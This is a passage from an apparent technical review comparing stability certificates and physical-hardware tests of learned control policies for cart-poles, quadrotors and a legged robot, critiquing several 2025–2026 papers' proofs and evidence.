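Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, aim for a certificate on a much larger system: a four-legged robot that does a handstand on a moving platform. Alongside a PPO policy, they train a network that outputs a positive definite matrix $M(x)$, which measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories. If $A_{cl}$ is the derivative of the closed loop with respect to the state, the distances shrink exponentially when

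$$A_{cl}^TM+MA_{cl}+\dot M+\alpha M \preceq 0$$

at every state. Training adds a penalty wherever a sampled state violates a related condition. Such a penalty can make violations rarer, but it can't prove that there are none between the samples.

Zinage and colleagues intend their Theorem 1 to close this gap. It assumes smooth dynamics, although a robot's forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. It also assumes known bounds on the dynamics, the sensors and the slopes of both networks. The guarantee covers only the states that training explored, and they assume that the robot never leaves those states, which a designer would normally want a stability proof to establish.

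Even with these assumptions, the theorem does not give a certificate because it contains a sign error. It adds up several nonnegative terms that measure how fast neighbouring trajectories could separate, and treats the loop as stable if the sum is less than $\alpha$, which makes faster convergence easier to certify. For the unstable system $\dot x=x$ with $M=1$ and no control, the sum is 2, so the theorem would certify convergence at $\alpha=3$, even though the matrix condition gives $1+1+3=5$, which is not negative. The paper's proof correctly adds $\alpha$ to the other terms, but the theorem subtracts it. With the correct sign, the total would have to be negative but is always positive, so the test can never succeed.

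The penalty may still help in practice. In a table covering 2,500 episodes, ContractionPPO never failed and plain PPO failed 99% of the time. The paper's text instead gives failure rates of 10% and 89%, respectively. Either pair suggests a large improvement, but the evidence comes from tests rather than a proof.

### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method covers. Entries in the performance column are the least comparable because the studies used different baselines and only some measured a cost.

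| Method | Largest system | Disturbances covered | Guarantee | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Donti and colleagues) | 6 state variables | state-dependent, within a known linear bound | convergence from a level set of $V$ | average cost on the cart-pole up 17% for PPO and 170% for MBP |
| Box check (Wang, Weng and Daniel) | linear cart-pole, 4 | measurement errors of fixed size | the state stays in a box | none, since the policy does not change |
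| Youla-REN (Barbara and colleagues) | linear cart-pole, 4 | noise and an unknown constant pole mass | stability from every state of the linear model | cost close to that of LQG with a known mass |
| Trained $L_2$-gain bound (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak) | pendulum, 2 plus 2 in the controller | torque of fixed size, or errors proportional to the command | the state stays in a verified region | not measured, since training maximised the region |
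| Verified Lyapunov network (Wei and colleagues) | robot arm, 8 | state-dependent, within a known bound | the state ends up near the target from a verified region | less control effort than LQR on the pendulum |

Urieli's projection would belong between the first and fourth rows, with polynomial dynamics and an adjustable gain, but it has no measured results.

For the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, verification by search seems preferable to the linear projection. It takes minutes, happens once before deployment and uses the nonlinear equations directly. But it can fail, and the designer then has to train again, whereas a projected policy has its proof from the start. The projection also scales better, because the computation it requires grows only polynomially with the number of states and commands, according to Donti and colleagues. For a machine with twelve state variables, the projection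 may be the only practical choice of the two, if the designer can find a valid disturbance bound small enough for the matrix inequality to have a solution.

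## Tests on physical cart-poles and quadrotors

A stability proof applies to a physical machine only to the extent that the model matches the machine. Physical tests include the friction, delay and motor lag that models often omit, so they can expose failures that a simulation missed. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because experimenters disturb the machine with fans, weights and taps rather than searching for the disturbance that degrades control most.

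### Evolved policies and a linear controller

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) compared neural policies with a linear controller on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. They trained the policies with an evolution strategy, not with PPO or gradients through the dynamics. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, each with small random changes to its weights, simulates complete runs with each copy, and shifts the network's weights towards those of the copies that did best. They scored the copies on the simulated scenarios where the current policy did worst. They trained one version without noise and another with small random errors in its measurements and commands.

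After training, Curcio and colleagues verify the policy statistically by simulating it in new random scenarios. A run fails if it breaks a limit on position, angle or speed, or earns less than a set minimum reward. If no run fails, they conclude with 99% confidence that the policy would fail in fewer than 1% of such scenarios. By the usual formula, 459 runs without a failure are enough for this conclusion. If the policy passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and train again. If it fails, they add the failed scenarios to the training set and retry. Each retry gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, so the true confidence in the final policy may be below 99%.

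The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's certified region on the cart-pole and 224 times as large on the quadrotor. If these figures are volumes, as the problem statement suggests, the regions grew by about 57% per axis on both machines. The quadrotor's figure is larger because it has twelve state variables instead of four.

The linear controller has a deterministic certificate because a matrix inequality gives both its gain and a quadratic Lyapunov function. However, this inequality does not include disturbances, unlike the one used to design robust LQR in the 2020 benchmark. The hardware trials therefore compare the neural policies with a linear controller designed without accounting for disturbances, and do not show how robust LQR would have performed.

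Four policies trained with SAC failed the statistical test even in the smaller region. They broke a limit in 3 to 14% of cart-pole scenarios and 5 to 48% of quadrotor scenarios, so Curcio and colleagues did not try them on hardware. The SAC policies also had far less computing time. Training one for the cart-pole took about four hours on one processor core, while the noise-free evolution run took two and a half hours on 1,000.

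On the physical cart-pole, each run lasted 20 seconds and started with the cart 10, 20 or 28 cm from its target. A powerful fan supplied the disturbance. The table gives settling times and average position errors.

| Start | Fan | Linear controller | Evolved policy | Evolved policy, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | off | 19.1 s, 1.0 cm | 15.4 s, 0.8 cm | 1.2 s, 0.4 cm |
| 20 cm | off | 20.0 s, 2.3 cm | 14.0 s, 0.8 cm | 1.4 s, 0.5 cm |
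| 28 cm | off | 19.3 s, 0.8 cm | 18.8 s, 0.8 cm | 1.7 s, 0.3 cm |
| 10 cm | on | 18.4 s, 4.3 cm | 18.2 s, 2.8 cm | 1.4 s, 3.1 cm |
| 20 cm | on | 19.4 s, 4.5 cm | 19.0 s, 3.0 cm | 1.7 s, 2.7 cm |
| 28 cm | on | 2.4 s, 1.2 cm | 20.0 s, 2.8 cm | 1.2 s, 0.3 cm |

The long settling times probably mean that the cart kept drifting slightly out of tolerance until late in the run. They do not indicate instability, because all three controllers kept the pole up, with an average angle error of at most 1.4 degrees. The noise-trained policy settled much faster, within two seconds every time.

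Other differences are harder to interpret. From 28 cm, the linear controller settled eight times faster with the fan on than with it off. The fan is unlikely to have helped that much, so settling times probably vary a lot from run to run. Curcio and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each condition.

The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 metre cage. Its policies set the thrust of each rotor directly, without a conventional flight controller. All three controllers performed about equally well in a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, where each flew three consecutive runs. On the real drone, the noise-trained policy had the lowest average tracking error with and without the fan. The other evolved policy finished faster but less accurately. The linear controller was slower without the fan and failed with it. Curcio and colleagues give the flight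 times and errors only in plots and do not state the number of real flights.

They attribute the linear controller's failure to errors in its model combined with the fan. This explanation is plausible and matches plain LQR's failures in the 2020 benchmark. But the waypoints may also have taken the drone outside the small region that the linear certificate covers.

Passing the statistical test did not guarantee success outside the training simulator. Curcio and colleagues tested the policies from the first stage of training, which had passed in the smaller region. The cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed its course in the manufacturer's simulator. They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. Their cart-pole results do not fully support this, because the first-stage policy trained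 with noise did complete the task.

### RAPTOR: strikes, added weight and fans

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) tested a single policy on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. They used SAC to train 1,000 teacher policies, each for a different simulated drone, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network has a memory, so it can infer a drone's characteristics from how the drone responds to commands. It controls the four motors directly.

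In one test, somebody hit a hovering drone from below with a tool, tilting it by more than 90 degrees. It lost height but recovered. When the tool rested on top of a flying drone, the policy adjusted to the extra weight and returned the drone to the correct height. A larger drone hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached and followed trajectories with half that load. It also flew outdoors in wind of about 7 m/s, with gusts of up to 10 m/s, without visible instability. Other drones flew in front of a strong fan or with up to three of their four propellers replaced by a different type, although every simulated drone had four identical propellers.

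These recoveries are strong evidence that a neural policy can withstand large disturbances not included in its training. During training, random forces had a standard deviation of at most 10% of the drone's spare thrust, and no simulated drone had mismatched propellers. However, Eschmann and colleagues present the strikes as filmed examples and do not report the number of attempts or failures, so the results do not show how reliably the policy recovers.

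### PPO above a conventional controller

In Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, PPO handles navigation but not stabilisation. The policy chooses a velocity that will take a 50-gram drone through a gate, and a conventional controller turns this into motor commands. The main version uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which corrects the thrust by comparing the desired acceleration $a_c$ with the measured acceleration $a$:

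$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{old}} + (a_c - a),$$

where $\tau$ is thrust per unit of mass. The measured acceleration already includes the effect of the wind, so the controller needs no wind model. The other version uses the drone's default PID controller.

Habel and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with one gate and one fan, then flew each version ten times in each of four real settings.

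| Setting | Completed with INDI | Completed with PID |
|---|---|---|
| Six gates, no wind | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Six gates, four fixed fans | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Four gates, one fan following the drone | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Four gates, one of them moving, and a following fan | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. In the third setting, the INDI flights even encountered stronger wind than the PID flights, up to 3.5 m/s against 1.7 m/s. Habel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the low-level controller, but they plot separate training curves for policies learned with INDI and with PID, so the learned policies may also have contributed. The flights show that a PPO planner can work well on top of a good stabilising controller, but they are not evidence that PPO can stabilise the drone by itself.

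In *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026) flew quadrotors using PPO policies, MPC and a policy trained, like MBP, by gradients through a simulator. All of these controllers commanded total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional onboard controller tracked. The gradient-trained policy also received a running estimate of the disturbance. The table gives average position errors in centimetres on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. PPO and MPC each have two entries because Zhou and colleagues tested each with two ways of estimating the disturbance.

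| Disturbance | Gradient-trained, updating its estimate | Gradient-trained, estimate frozen | PPO | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in and out of ground effect | 6.4 | 14.4 | 7.1 and 8.6 | 9.7 and 8.3 |
| Wind varying from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s | 8.8 | 10.8 | 10.0 and 9.4 | 11.0 and 9.9 |
| Hanging load, 20% of the drone's weight | 6.7 | 15.2 | 7.4 and 7.2 | 9.7 and 7.2 |

The gradient-trained policy had the lowest error in every test, but only while it updated its estimate. With the estimate frozen, its error under the hanging load more than doubled and exceeded that of both PPO policies and both MPC controllers. The result is therefore weak evidence that gradient training itself lowers error. Updating the estimate also adds a feedback loop, for which Zhou and colleagues offer no stability guarantee. They warn that such a loop can produce sudden bursts of error when conditions change quickly,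 although they did not observe any.

### Delays, motors and wrong models

Full-state simulations usually give the controller exact, immediate measurements. On some of the RAPTOR drones, velocity readings came directly from an external motion-capture system, and the drones slowly oscillated up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Adding onboard accelerometer data greatly reduced the oscillation. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) reports that a learned policy for a drone that lands on wheels could not transfer to hardware unless training accounted for a 20-millisecond delay and the motors' response.

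A control loop that tolerates a delay or a disturbance alone can become unstable when both are present. In the one-variable system $\dot x=x+u+w$, a gain of 5 withstands $w=2.5x$ when there is no measurement delay. Without a disturbance, it tolerates a delay of up to 0.28 seconds. With $w=2.5x$, the limit drops to 0.22 seconds, so a delay of 0.25 seconds makes the state diverge. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) found a similar interaction for a pendulum on a moving board, where a longer delay and motion along two axes did more harm together than their separate effects would suggest.

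Motors also add lag. Eschmann and colleagues sampled time constants of 0.03 to 0.1 seconds for a motor speeding up. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the motor completes only 18% of a commanded change within 0.02 seconds, the time step of the benchmark's quadrotor. The benchmark's equations omit this lag, so thrust changes instantly.

A policy can also command motions that damage the machine. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy with TD3 to swing a cart-pole's pendulum upright. It worked in simulation, but on the real machine it switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. A filter that smoothed the commands protected the hardware in later experiments.

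Their balancing policy did better: in five recorded runs, it recovered from hand taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. They trained it on a detailed model of the machine with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO.

An earlier experiment on the same cart-pole shows how much the training model can matter. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained another REINFORCE policy on a simplified linear model without friction. It balanced the pole in simulation but failed on the physical machine. With the published parameters, the simplified model has only 59% of the cart's total damping, counting the motor's electrical damping. But the missing friction cannot fully explain the failure, because the policy also balanced the pole in simulation with the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly too far. Testing the policy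 on the detailed model would therefore have given little warning of the failure.

LQR can perform poorly with an inaccurate model too. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) tested two linear controllers on a rotary pendulum, which balances on a turning arm instead of a cart. LQR designed from rough estimates of mass and length kept the pendulum upright in nine of ten trials but did not hold it near the centre. A linear controller trained over a range of masses and lengths kept it upright in all ten trials and near the centre in nine.

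### What fans and taps leave untested

A tap or a strike moves the machine to a new state and then stops, so it tests the region of attraction rather than whether the loop can withstand a disturbance that persists and grows with the state. An added weight is a constant change in the dynamics. A fixed fan produces a force that depends on where the drone is, but its operator does not adjust it to exploit the drone's errors. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), for example, set the wind speeds in advance at 0, 3.75 and 5 m/s.

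The hand-held fan in GustPilot comes closer to an adversarial disturbance because a person kept it pointed at the drone. But that person was trying to keep the drone in the wind, not to amplify its oscillations, and people react too slowly to follow a small drone's rapid changes in tilt.

An experimenter could attack a real machine more systematically by adding optimised errors to its motor commands in software. This would test disturbances at the plant input, but it could not imitate every force on the pole or the airframe, and each successful attack might damage the machine. Most of the indoor flights also relied on motion capture, which measures position much more accurately than the sensors most drones use outdoors. They therefore provide little evidence about the fragile feedback loops that can arise when a controller has to estimate the machine's state.

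Even under natural disturbances, a few successful runs don't rule out a high failure rate. GustPilot's ten successes in ten flights with INDI among four fixed fans are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. For five successes in five runs, the limit is 45%. Meeting the standard that Curcio and colleagues set in simulation would take 459 consecutive successes, or about two and a half hours of balancing at 20 seconds per run. That is feasible for a cart-pole but much harder for a drone that may crash. Even then, the result would bound the failure rate only for the fan and starting positions tested.
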